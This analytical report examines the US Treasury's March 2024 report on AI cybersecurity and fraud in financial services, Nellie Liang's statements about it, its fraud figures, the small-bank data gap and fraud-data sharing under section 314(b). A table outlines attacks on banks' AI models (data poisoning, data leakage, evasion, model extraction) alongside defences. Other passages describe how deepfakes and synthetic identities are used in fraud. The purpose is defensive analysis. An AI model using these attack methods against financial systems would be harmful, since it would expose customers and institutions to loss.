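# Nellie Liang and the US Treasury's March 2024 report on AI, cybersecurity and fraud in finance

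## How the report was made and what Nellie Liang said about it

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* is a 51-page report on how American financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to stop hackers and fraudsters, and how those attackers use AI against the firms. Treasury published it on 27 March 2024. Nellie Liang, then Under Secretary for Domestic Finance, a post covering Treasury's policy on banks, financial markets and federal borrowing, presented it to the public.

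President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Treasury Secretary 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions could best manage "AI-specific cybersecurity risks". Treasury published the report on 27 March 2024, one day before the deadline. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

That clause did not mention fraud. Treasury added the topic, reasoning that banks' use of AI to catch fraud offered lessons for managing AI cybersecurity risk, and that fraudsters increasingly exploit gaps in cybersecurity. Much of the report's most concrete material is about fraud.

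Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection led the work, according to the department's press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024). The office carries out Treasury's duties as the federal agency that helps the financial industry protect its infrastructure, but it does not supervise banks or write rules for them.

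### Basic terms

The report defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. Treasury took this definition from the order, which had taken it from a federal statute. It is broad enough to cover both chatbots and models that score card payments for signs of fraud. Generative AI is the narrower class of systems that produce new text, images, audio, video or code modelled on their training data. The difference matters throughout the report because many financial institutions had used older kinds of AI against fraud for more than a decade but were approaching generative AI cautiously.

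A synthetic identity is a fake person whom a fraudster creates from pieces of real people's information and uses to open accounts or borrow. A core provider is a company that supplies the main software a smaller bank or credit union uses to handle deposits, loans and payments.

Treasury also named two differences between large and small institutions. The capability gap is the difference in their ability to build AI systems in-house, and the fraud data divide is the difference in how much fraud data they have for training detection models.

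Several organisations come up repeatedly. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) is an industry-led non-profit of about 50 trade associations, market utilities and major firms, which works with the government on the security of the financial system. Its government counterpart, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), brings the financial regulators together. Firms have shared information about cyberthreats through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) since 1999. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

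### The 42 interviews

Treasury drew its findings from 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023. Several FSSCC committees and the private-sector members of the Cloud Executive Steering Group helped it reach participants. Treasury had launched the group, a partnership chaired by financial-sector leaders, after a February 2023 report on cloud computing.

The FSSCC's Research and Development Committee also held discussions on AI in the autumn of 2023 and invited Treasury to take part. In February 2024 the FSSCC published the results as a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector*, which Treasury attached to the March 2024 report as an annex. The paper is useful as a statement of the industry's position, including its wish for flexible regulation. But it is a poor independent check on the interviews, because the committee organised its discussions to inform Treasury's report and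 is listed among the interview participants.

That list, in Annex B, is alphabetical and has no categories. Sorted by main business, the 42 names divide as follows.

| Type of organisation | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, vendors and consultancies | 14 | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bitsight, Darktrace Federal, DXC Technology, FIS, Fiserv, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oliver Wyman, Quantexa, Trail of Bits |
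| Large banks | 10 | Ally Financial, Bank of America, Capital One, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, Truist, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo |
| Industry bodies | 6 | American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, FS-ISAC, FSSCC Research and Development Committee, Institute of International Finance, Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association |
| Small banks and credit unions | 5 | Chesapeake Bank, Lewis & Clark Bank, Northwest Preferred Federal Credit Union, Optus Bank, Passumpsic Bank |
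| Other financial firms | 4 | Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, Mastercard, Moody's, TIAA |
| Federal agencies | 2 | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), NIST |
| Research non-profits | 1 | FinRegLab |

Large banks outnumber small ones two to one, and companies that sell technology or advice are the largest group. None of the six industry bodies represents only community banks or only credit unions, and no consumer group is among the participants. FinCEN, counted here as an external participant, is a bureau of Treasury. Some participants could be grouped differently (Mastercard also sells fraud tools to banks), but moving one or two would not change the overall pattern.

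Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and how a firm carries it out. A large bank's description of how it trains a fraud model on its own records, for example, is good evidence that at least one bank does so. Interviews can also reveal concerns that a questionnaire might miss, but they cannot show how common a practice is. Treasury generally attributed its findings to "most", "many" or "several" participants without giving counts, and only 19 of the 42 participants are financial firms. A phrase like "most financial institutions" therefore describes at most 19 companies in a sector of thousands.

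The evidence on small institutions is even more limited. Treasury interviewed five directly and got the rest of its information about them from vendors, trade bodies and larger firms. Those five may not be typical, because a community bank that gives Treasury a long interview about AI is probably more engaged with the subject than its neighbours. If so, the ordinary small bank may be further behind than the interviews suggest.

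According to the Treasury, every participant noted that existing domestic rules leave room for prudent innovation. Their agreement would be more informative if the list had included anyone with a reason to disagree, such as a group representing borrowers. Most participants were regulated firms, their suppliers or their trade associations, and they were talking to a government department.

At least one supplier was open about its purpose. IBM (2024) wrote on its community site that its cloud team had engaged with Treasury to get the "thoughts and concerns" of its Financial Services Cloud Council's members into the report. The report also took two statistics from IBM: that the average data breach cost $4.45 million in 2023, and that organisations using AI and automation to detect risk reported lower breach costs. IBM sells tools of that kind, so it has an interest in both findings, though they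 may still be accurate.

### What Treasury left out

Treasury wrote that the report's observations reflect the participants' perceptions and that it did not intend them as "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage or terminology". The caveat about terminology matters because the participants could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" means, so two firms that told Treasury they used AI for security may have meant quite different things. One participant avoided the phrase and preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that people still make the final decision. Others complained that vendors described their AI products in ways that did not match how the products seemed to work.

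The report also has no legal force. The Treasury stated in the press release that the report "does not impose any requirements" and neither endorses nor discourages the use of AI in finance. Existing law on risk management, data security and consumer protection still applies to a bank's AI, as it does to its other technology.

The report does not cover consumer and investor protection, financial stability, or disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. In a footnote, Treasury also excluded bias, unethical uses and false outputs. It described existing regulation at some length but took no position on whether it has gaps that call for new laws, rules or guidance.

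These exclusions keep the report close to what the order had asked for, but they are hard to maintain when discussing fraud. Industry representatives told Treasury that the historical data used in fraud-detection models could contain biases, for example by overrepresenting certain demographic groups in fraud cases. Treasury noted the point but treated it as beyond the report's scope. The report therefore includes one large firm's estimate of how much fraud its models prevented, but doesn't estimate how many honest customers such models wrongly block.

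### Liang's statement of 27 March 2024

Liang's public contribution to the launch was two sentences in the press release. In the first, she said that AI "is redefining cybersecurity and fraud in the financial services sector" and that the Biden administration was committed to helping financial institutions use new technology while guarding against threats to "operational resiliency and financial stability". In the second, she credited Treasury's earlier partnership with industry on cloud computing and said that the report "lays out a clear vision" of how institutions can "safely map out their business lines" and disrupt fast-changing fraud that uses AI. The rest of the release, including its summary of ten next steps, is the department's text.

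Liang's comment on the cloud partnership fits how Treasury gathered its evidence, but her other claims go further than the findings. "Redefining" is a strong word given that, according to Treasury, many industry experts believe firms can manage most AI-related cyber risks as they manage the risks of other IT systems. Liang also named financial stability as something to safeguard, a subject the report excludes.

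The "clear vision" is even harder to find. *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, more accurately called the report a "digest" of uses, threats, recommended practices and challenges that industry stakeholders had shared. The chapter on best practices mostly describes what the interviewed firms said they were already doing, though it does contain some direct advice, such as six requests that a bank should consider making of any vendor whose product includes AI. Its consistent theme is that firms should handle AI risk within their existing risk management. That could be called a cautious vision, but the chapter contains no plan for mapping out business lines, although it has plenty on mapping AI risks to existing controls and mapping where data comes from.

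The mismatch is clearer on fraud. Liang spoke of disrupting it, while Treasury found "little progress" in sharing the data that would help smaller institutions do so. The ten next steps are also tentative. Treasury would "facilitate conversations" with core providers and "explore opportunities" to extend AI to smaller institutions, and it wrote in the heading of one step that regulation "remains an open question". These differences are unsurprising, because officials' launch statements are promotional by nature, but they are a reason not to cite Liang's words as the department's findings.

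### Her later statements on AI

Eight weeks later, Liang spoke about AI at greater length and covered more subjects at a roundtable in Paris. The hosts were the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Liang chaired the FSB's standing committee on assessing vulnerabilities. OECD's *AI in Finance Roundtable Agenda* (2024) lists her as keynote speaker on 22 May 2024. Orrick's *FSB’s Liang speaks on AI in finance* (2024), the fuller of two published summaries, wrongly gives the date as 4 June.

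According to the law firm Orrick, Liang treated model risk as a major concern. Model risk is the danger that a firm relies on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. She argued that careful design and good control of data could reduce it. She also warned that AI may create or strengthen links between financial firms, so that trouble at one could spread to others. She raised concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias as well. Financial stability and harm to consumers were thus central to the speech, though both were outside the scope of the March 2024 report.

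Liang's starting point for regulating AI was existing rules: the principles of model risk management, those for managing the risks of outside suppliers, and consumer protection law. Regulators would then have to assess whether AI brings new risks that call for changes. XBRL International's *FSB highlights importance of data quality in AI for financial stability* goes slightly further, saying that Liang advocated enhancing existing frameworks. It also puts data quality at the centre of the speech, which may partly reflect XBRL International's own work promoting a standard for digital business reporting. Because both summaries paraphrase Liang, they are not precise enough to establish whether she wanted the rules enhanced or only wanted regulators to assess whether they need to change.

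The speech overlapped with the March report most directly on fraud. Liang said, in Orrick's paraphrase, that policymakers would explore using AI to spot anomalies in data and to counter illicit finance, and would look to comprehensive databases to improve fraud detection. Treasury had found that such databases were missing. Her view that AI could transform finance was mainly a forecast. The FSB, summarising the roundtable as a whole, judged that generative AI did "not seem transformational at present", at least in regulated institutions, where its use was largely exploratory.

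Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen also turned to wider risks in a speech she was to give on 6 June. Reuters' *Yellen to warn of 'significant risks' from use of AI in finance* (2024) reported excerpts in which she said that AI-related risks had moved towards the top of the agenda of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the body of US regulators that watches for threats to the financial system.

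On the same day, Treasury announced a public request for information on AI in finance. Liang's statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *US Treasury Requests Information on AI Use in Finance* (2024), expressed pride in Treasury's "key role in spurring responsible innovation" and said that talking to stakeholders improved the department's understanding. ExecutiveGov (2024) quoted her closing assurance that the administration would foster innovation while protecting "consumers, investors, and our financial system".

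The request partly made up for the March report's narrow sample, because anyone could answer it. It drew 103 comment letters, including some from consumer advocacy groups, according to *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Treasury's press release for the report that followed in December 2024. Liang's statement in that release was more modest than her March statement. She said Treasury was continuing to engage with stakeholders "to deepen its understanding" of how the financial sector uses AI and of the opportunities and risks involved.

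## How AI helps fraudsters and attackers, and the defences the report advises

The financial firms that Treasury interviewed consistently named impersonation as a chief concern about the criminal use of AI. Most of their representatives also said that successful attacks so far had relied mainly on faked identities and social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access). The report's discussion of fraud is therefore the part closest to what criminals were doing in 2024. Much of the rest concerns attacks that firms expected but had seen little of.

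### Impersonating customers and colleagues

*Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, an analysis by FinCEN, Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes three steps banks use to establish who someone is. At validation, the bank checks that the claimed identity exists by comparing names, numbers and documents with official or credit-bureau records. At verification, it checks that the identity belongs to the applicant, for instance by matching a face on camera with the photo on a driving licence. Authentication comes later, when the customer logs in or moves money, and relies on something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint).

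AI threatens identity checks that depend on how a person looks, sounds or behaves. Some banks recognise customers by comparing a caller's voice with earlier speech, but a generative model can imitate that voice. A deepfake, an AI-made likeness of a real person, can supply the moving face that a video check compares with a photograph. Some banks also measure keystroke dynamics, the rhythm in which a customer types, but software can mimic that too. The U.S. Treasury judged all of these checks open to imitation, and wrote that even live video with a known client "may be no longer sufficient" to verify identity.

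The report gave two cases. In one, which was among the earliest on record, fraudsters reportedly used AI-generated audio of a chief executive's voice to ask a British subsidiary to pay a supplier. The subsidiary lost nearly $250,000. The fraudsters then asked for more, but could not convince their victims again.

The second case, from 2024, involved the engineering firm Arup. According to Biometric Update, an employee in Hong Kong received a message from someone posing as the chief financial officer and then joined a video conference with deepfakes of the officer and other executives. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). The Institute for Financial Integrity adds that the employee had doubts about the first email but went ahead after the supposed finance chief confirmed the instructions on the call.

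In both cases the fraudsters fooled staff at the company that was paying. They did not have to get past a bank's identity checks, because the person instructing the bank was presumably authorised to do so. The cases are good evidence that people can no longer trust a familiar face or voice on a call, but weaker evidence that banks' own voice and video checks were failing. Treasury seems to have inferred those failures from the state of the technology.

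Defending against this kind of fraud also requires measures beyond the bank's login checks. Debevoise's *Treasury’s Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024) recommends training staff to notice urgency, demands for secrecy and requests to skip controls, and adding verification for large transfers to new accounts.

### How a synthetic identity builds a credit record

Synthetic identity fraud can run for years because it doesn't impersonate a real person, who would usually notice and complain. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains how a synthetic identity acquires a financial history.

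The fraudster combines invented and stolen details into a fake identity, often using the Social Security number of a child, or of an elderly or homeless person who doesn't check their credit. The fraudster then applies for a loan or card under that identity. The lender checks with a credit bureau, finds no history and usually refuses, but the inquiry itself creates a credit file. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, sometimes a high-risk one, approves an application.

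From then on, the fraudster repays the fake customer's debts on time, so its credit score rises and lenders offer it more credit. Some fraudsters speed this up by having an existing borrower add the fake person to an account in good standing. Finally, the fraudster borrows up to every limit and disappears, which is known as a "bust-out".

A model that looks for missed payments will not detect synthetic identity fraud until it is too late. The Federal Reserve cites an estimate by ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, that traditional fraud models miss 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants.

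None of this required generative AI, and the Federal Reserve described the whole process in 2019. Treasury says only that AI "may" help fraudsters create more sophisticated fakes. Fraudsters would most likely use it to produce supporting material, since they already gave their invented identities false documents and social media accounts with borrowed photographs.

### What the fraud figures measure

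Treasury supported its account with three prominent figures, none of which measures fraud caused by AI.

The report's introduction puts the cost of synthetic identity fraud at more than $6 billion a year. Its chapter on threats identifies this as an estimate for 2016 by the consultancy Auriemma Group. Treasury took the number from a white paper by the Federal Reserve (2020), which warned that differing definitions make the cost hard to quantify. Treasury's footnote wrongly dates that paper to July 2023.

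The original analysis was also more tentative. According to Frank on Fraud's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Losses Are $6 Billion Annually*, Auriemma attributed "up to 20%" of credit losses to synthetic identities. Treasury repeated the figure without the "up to". Auriemma's Ira Goldman said synthetic identities were extremely difficult to tell apart from customers in financial hardship. The estimate may include some real people who couldn't pay.

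Treasury also reported that 87% of surveyed companies had extended credit to synthetic customers. The figure comes from *Financial Jeopardy* (2023), an online survey that Wakefield Research ran for Deduce, a vendor that benefits if the problem looks large. Wakefield questioned 500 fraud and risk professionals, several of whom could have worked for the same company. Only 76% believed that their organisation had synthetic customers, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%, though closed accounts might explain part of the gap. The survey's other headline figure, a 17% rise in synthetic fraud over two years, is an average of the respondents' own estimates. Treasury acknowledged that the researchers could not tie the rise to AI.

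The largest number, FinCEN's $212 billion, is the least relevant. It is the value of all identity-related suspicious activity that financial institutions reported in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It covers cheque fraud, forged records and money laundering through third parties, and may include payments that never went through and sums counted twice. (Treasury's footnote dates this analysis to January 2022, but FinCEN published it on 9 January 2024, according to Orrick's *FinCEN report on identity fraud in 2021 outlines statistics and processes* (2024).)

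FinCEN's separate category for synthetic identities contained only about 3,000 reports, worth $182 million. Auriemma's estimate is more than thirty times that amount. The two figures cover different years, but a likelier reason for the gap is that institutions can report only the fake identities they recognise, and may write off losses from the rest as ordinary bad debt.

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, victims filed 22,364 such complaints and reported $893 million in losses, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. AI-related cases made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

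iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. These persuade people to hand over their own money, so they need not involve deceiving a bank about anyone's identity.

The FBI said its figures could be too low, because a victim who never realises a voice was synthetic will not mention AI. Victims can also blame AI wrongly. With no earlier year for comparison, the FBI's figures cannot be used to measure growth. Still, they are better evidence than anything Treasury had in 2024, and they show a substantial problem that accounts for a small part of recorded online crime.

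The consultancy KPMG (2026) found that deepfakes and generative AI were "not yet prevalent in case volumes" in scams, although everyone expected them to increase. They were already appearing in falsified identity documents, fake bank websites and investment scams featuring well-known people.

In the short article *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, Raja Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes a newer variant in which scammers use AI to mimic elderly or dead people and intercept inherited accounts. Qasim does not say how many such cases there have been.

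### Other attacks, and attacks on AI itself

Treasury listed several other ways attackers can use AI. Language models can write phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords, and use social media posts to tailor them to wealthy customers. They can also help produce malware or slightly altered versions of it, which security software may miss if it looks only for known code. Attackers can find weaknesses in software with AI tools built for defenders. Criminals can also make an attack more effective by spreading AI-generated disinformation alongside it.

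Banks' own AI systems are targets as well. Treasury defined four kinds of attack, and Debevoise supplied examples and defences for them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible result at a bank | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | A fraud detector can't tell fraudulent payments from honest ones | Restrict access to models and data, and log changes |
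| Data leakage | Draws confidential information out of a working model | The system reveals customers' personal data | Limit which data the system can reach |
| Evasion | Crafts an input that produces a desired answer | An unsuitable applicant gets a loan | Train the model on such inputs and keep human review |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by questioning it repeatedly | The attacker studies the copy for weaknesses | Limit how much each user can obtain |

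Only "a few" of the interviewed institutions had started examining these attacks, and Treasury described no case of one succeeding against a bank. Debevoise judged, fairly it seems, that the report "did not break new ground" on threats but gave firms a helpful inventory.

### The advice to banks

Treasury's most concrete advice on impersonation concerns authentication. NIST had recommended phasing out text-message codes several years earlier. Treasury listed stronger replacements, including hardware security keys and app-based passkeys, and noted that they cost more. These methods help against deepfakes because customers prove they have a device that holds a secret, which a convincing face cannot supply. Treasury also warned banks against switching off checks that run in the background, such as those on a customer's location and device.

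A security key gives a bank less protection when a customer first applies, because an applicant with a synthetic identity can enrol a key like anyone else. This is one reason Treasury addressed digital identity credentials separately. A key would not have protected Arup either, because its deceived employee could have used it in good faith.

Treasury suggested that banks ask vendors to disclose how much their products use AI, give notice of changes and describe their security practices. It also suggested asking vendors to explain the life cycle of the model and its data, the possible effects on the bank's customers, and any underlying models from other companies. Asking about other companies' models is particularly useful because many firms told Treasury that their vendors' own suppliers provided some of the AI. But banks may not get answers, as the FSSCC's annexed paper reported that vendors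 varied in how much they revealed about their testing.

Treasury advised banks to protect the data used to train and test AI models as carefully as the data in their live systems. Firms may once have treated training and test data as low risk, but anyone who alters it can change how a model behaves. Treasury also advised that a ban on entering customer information into outside search tools should cover generative AI tools.

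Treasury wanted banks to include AI risks in their existing risk management, which many organise as "three lines of defence": the business unit manages the risks of its own systems, a separate risk and compliance function supports and checks it, and auditors test whether the controls work. Interviewed firms said they listed their AI risks, matched them to existing controls and looked for gaps. Treasury also advised banks to choose tools that suit the task, and so to avoid generative AI where they must be able to explain a result.

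### Two judgements against the evidence of 2026

Treasury thought attackers using new AI tools would probably have the advantage "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. It reported that many industry experts thought most AI-related cyber risks could be managed like other IT risks, but some institutions told Treasury that existing frameworks might be inadequate for generative AI.

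Both judgements were tested in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit hidden software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks at the Treasury to discuss it, according to Banking Exchange's *US Officials Sound Alarm Over Advanced AI Cyber Risks*. Bessent called the model "a step change" in power and predicted that other companies would follow, according to Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. He later told Fox News that the meeting had been "less dramatic" than it seemed.

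The 2024 report rightly warned that AI could shorten the time needed to find and exploit a flaw, letting attackers move faster than defenders could patch. Contrary to that forecast, some defenders got ahead at first, because Anthropic initially gave Mythos to a small group of organisations so that they could secure critical software. That lead was temporary, since Anthropic expected others to release similar models within 18 months. It is also of little use to a bank whose suppliers are slow to issue fixes. The FBI's figures show that criminals profit from using AI for fraud, but not that they have gained an advantage over defenders.

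The comparison with other IT risks has held up for defences, since the recommended measures are familiar to IT departments. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) summarises a letter to G20 finance ministers in which the FSB's chair called for better handling of software flaws and stronger recovery plans, including the ability to rebuild systems from scratch. A G7 statement also encourages firms to update their risk frameworks, according to the law firm BCLP.

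The comparison is weaker for problems that affect many firms at once. The FSB's chair warned of "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", because so many of them depend on the same technology providers. One bank's risk management, however good, cannot remove a flaw in software that the whole industry uses. The 2024 report set financial stability aside, so it hardly considered this possibility.

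Managing AI through existing controls also requires somebody to check those controls. In a letter to Bessent of 3 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Trump administration was weakening the checks. She criticised a proposal by two bank regulators to narrow the meaning of an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Under the proposal, examiners could act on a cyber weakness only if it was "likely", rather than just possible, to cause the bank material financial harm. Warren also objected to the loss of almost a third of the workforce at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which scans banks' systems for weaknesses.

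Warren asked eight questions, including whether Treasury had assessed the proposal's effect on cyber risk, what it was doing about banks' reliance on shared vendors, and whether it had reviewed the rules on security testing. She opposed the administration's wider deregulation of banks, and her letter cites no case of attackers breaching a bank with a model like Mythos. But her point about examiners has merit, because AI can now uncover many flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and an examiner will struggle to show that any one of them is likely to cause serious losses. The proposal does accept that cybersecurity deficiencies can count as unsafe, so its effect would depend largely on how examiners and courts interpret "likely".

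Five days later, Warren said in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the process for reviewing advanced models in President Trump's new executive order on AI was "entirely optional". Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, told Bessent at a hearing that an earlier draft had been "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's participation in cybersecurity, FedScoop reported. Bessent maintained that the only change was to shorten the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse from 90 days to 30.

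## Why small institutions fall behind and why fraud data is not shared

Defending against AI-enabled fraud takes data, skilled staff and money, and small banks and credit unions have less of all three. Treasury argued that this gap pushes the sector to consolidate around its largest firms. Fraud-detection models improve with more and better data, and large institutions have more customers and so more recorded fraud to train on. Their models therefore block more fraud, and fraudsters turn to institutions with weaker defences, which fall further behind.

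### How well the evidence supports the argument

The evidence for the U.S. Treasury's argument gets weaker as the argument goes on. Treasury wrote that the accuracy of machine-learning systems "correlates directly" with the scale, variety and quality of their data. It cited no study, but the principle is standard in statistics. Large institutions, unsurprisingly, have more data. The small institutions Treasury interviewed said they had too little data to build their own anti-fraud models, even if they could overcome their other shortages.

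The claim that more data leads to less fraud is based on one large firm's estimate that models trained entirely on its own records had cut fraud by 50%. Treasury did not name the firm or say what period the estimate covered, whether the firm counted payments or dollars, or what defences the models replaced. Replacing poor rules with a decent model might halve fraud at a firm of any size, so the figure is weak evidence that large firms have an advantage.

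Treasury inferred that the blocked fraud "would likely shift" to smaller institutions. Testing this would require several years of fraud rates by size of institution, which Treasury did not provide. Community Banking Connections (2025), a Federal Reserve publication, calls community banks "prime targets" because their defences are simpler, but this does not show that fraud has shifted to them.

Fraudsters were clearly still targeting large banks in 2025. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given to a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association (ABA), cites a survey of 14 large banks. On average, each identified 26,196 scams that year in which criminals posed as the bank, 150% more than in 2024. But these scams work by deceiving customers, so better detection models may do little to deter them, and the survey included no small banks for comparison.

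"Several interviewees" thought there might be a risk of consolidation. The number of US banks had already been falling for decades, so even a clear rise in fraud at small banks would be hard to link to mergers.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why an institution's size matters when a new kind of fraud appears. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent and a new scam makes up 1% of fraudulent payments. The scam then accounts for one payment in 200,000.

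| | Payments a year | Fraudulent payments | Cases of the new scam | Time to see ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small bank | 2 million | 1,000 | 10 | A year |
| 200 small banks pooling data | 400 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | About two days |
| One large bank | 2 billion | 1 million | 10,000 | About nine hours |

Ten cases are too few to train a model on the scam, or even to test one properly. If a model caught seven of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93% (a 95% confidence interval). If it caught 1,400 of 2,000, the range would narrow to 68% to 72%.

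The large bank still has five times as many cases as the pool, but this matters much less than the pool's 200-fold advantage over a single small bank, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. The pool also collects cases fast enough to be useful, while a small bank would wait a year for its ten cases, by which time the fraudsters may have changed their method.

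The example assumes that all 200 banks have similar customers and label the scam the same way. The second assumption is doubtful. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026), an article on an initiative by the standards committee X9, argues that the US payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what it means. If some banks record the scam as a disputed payment and others as a hijacked account, pooling their records could hide the pattern.

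### Staff, cloud services and core providers

The gap comes from differences in resources and expertise as well as data. One firm told Treasury that about 400 of its employees worked on AI systems to prevent fraud, and some of the world's largest banks said they employed hundreds of AI developers. Smaller firms said they had neither the IT resources nor the expertise to develop models. Treasury also found that legal and compliance teams often lacked technical knowledge of AI. This is a problem even for banks that buy all their AI, because they still have to evaluate vendors' products.

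Institutions that already keep their data with a cloud provider have a head start because they can use AI tools there without moving the data first. Treasury called this gap "not insurmountable" for firms that can move to the cloud, and thought early adopters might shorten the process for those that follow.

Dependence on core providers may be harder to fix. A small bank's records are usually stored in its core provider's systems, and some small institutions told Treasury they had trouble getting their own data out. That makes it hard to train a model, try a rival vendor's product or contribute to a shared pool of fraud data. Treasury did not say how common the problem was, or whether it came from fees, contracts or incompatible formats.

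However, a small bank may not need to build its own model. American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud* pointed out that many vendors already offer smaller banks AI-based transaction monitoring. A vendor with hundreds of small customers could also pool their data, much as in the example. Treasury reported that institutions increasingly give vendors anonymised cybersecurity data to improve detection for all their customers, but it described no equivalent for fraud. It also noted that a bank has more control over a model it builds itself and can test it more thoroughly.

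Narayana Pappu, chief executive of the technology vendor Zendata, told SecureWorld that the largest barrier for smaller institutions was a lack of consistent, good-quality fraud data, "not model creation". He saw standardising such data as an opportunity for a start-up, a view that reflects his position as a vendor. Still, if small banks can buy models, the fraud data divide matters more than the capability gap.

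### Why firms share cyberthreats more readily than fraud data

Financial firms have well-established standards for sharing cyberthreat information, notably through FS-ISAC, but in 2024 there was no comparable clearinghouse for fraud data that could serve institutions of every size. Treasury noted this difference without fully explaining it. Much of it is probably due to what the data describes. A typical cyberthreat warning identifies a piece of malicious software or an attacker's internet address, so a bank can pass it on without revealing anything about its customers. A fraud record usually identifies a person or an account, and the person may be innocent.

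Sharing fraud data exposes banks to lawsuits. Eric Woodward, a key architect of the bank-owned company that runs the payment network Zelle, described the risk in an article carried by Fintech Nexus. If a bank wrongly reports a customer as a fraudster, the customer could hold it liable. If it wrongly clears a fraudster, the bank that relied on its answer could hold it liable. No US law specifically enabled or required banks to share fraud data, so it was safest to say nothing. Large banks also have the least to gain from sharing. For example, a large bank might put 10,000 cases into a common pool and get 2,000 back.

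Mistakes are likely, because a thief who opens an account in someone else's name can leave the victim with a record of fraud. Other cases are ambiguous. Woodward gave the example of a customer who loses a sports bet and then disputes the card payment, where it is unclear whether the dispute should affect the customer's mortgage application. Woodward said a company that collected such histories would start to resemble a credit bureau and would come under a law written for credit records rather than fraud records.

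Firms told Treasury that anonymising data could ease some of the privacy concerns. Pappu suggested differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that results reveal almost nothing about any one person. Both methods can help banks train a shared model, but neither lets a bank identify which account to block. Anonymising data doesn't remove bias either. If several banks have flagged one demographic group too often, a model trained on their pooled records could spread that bias to banks that didn't have it.

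### What section 314(b) permits

The main legal route for sharing is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Its safe harbour protects financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), the guidance in force when Treasury wrote its report, set out the conditions. Both institutions must register with FinCEN and keep the information secure. They may use it only for purposes related to money laundering or terrorist financing, which include deciding whether to open an account or carry out a transaction. They may not share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists.

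Criminals launder the proceeds of many kinds of fraud, so a bank could share its suspicions of fraud under these rules if it reasonably believed that laundering might be involved. But the fact sheet never plainly stated that suspected fraud was enough, and many banks remained wary of sharing.

FinCEN replaced the fact sheet on 12 June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, suspicion of fraud alone is now enough to share information, and institutions may do so in real time through electronic platforms. America's Credit Unions' *"Fraud" and the 314(b) Safe Harbor* lists what they may share, including device identification numbers, alerts from monitoring systems and decisions to close accounts. OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, highlights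 that a bank may share information without any reason to think it concerns the recipient's own customers. This matters for any pool of fraud data because a contributor can't know which bank a fraudster will try next.

Some of this was less new than it appeared. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* lists as one change that banks need not find fraud proceeds being laundered before they share data, but the 2020 fact sheet had already removed any need to identify specific proceeds. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, told American Banker that the update was "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier reading, which seems right. He also warned that no court had tested the safe harbour, and that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself.

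Legal doubt may also explain less of the reluctance to share fraud data than the industry suggests. Pape (2026) reports in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* that, by FinCEN's count, most of the information banks share under section 314(b) concerns fraud. Although some of this sharing may have happened in the three months since the new guidance, the count suggests that many participating banks had not waited for legal certainty.

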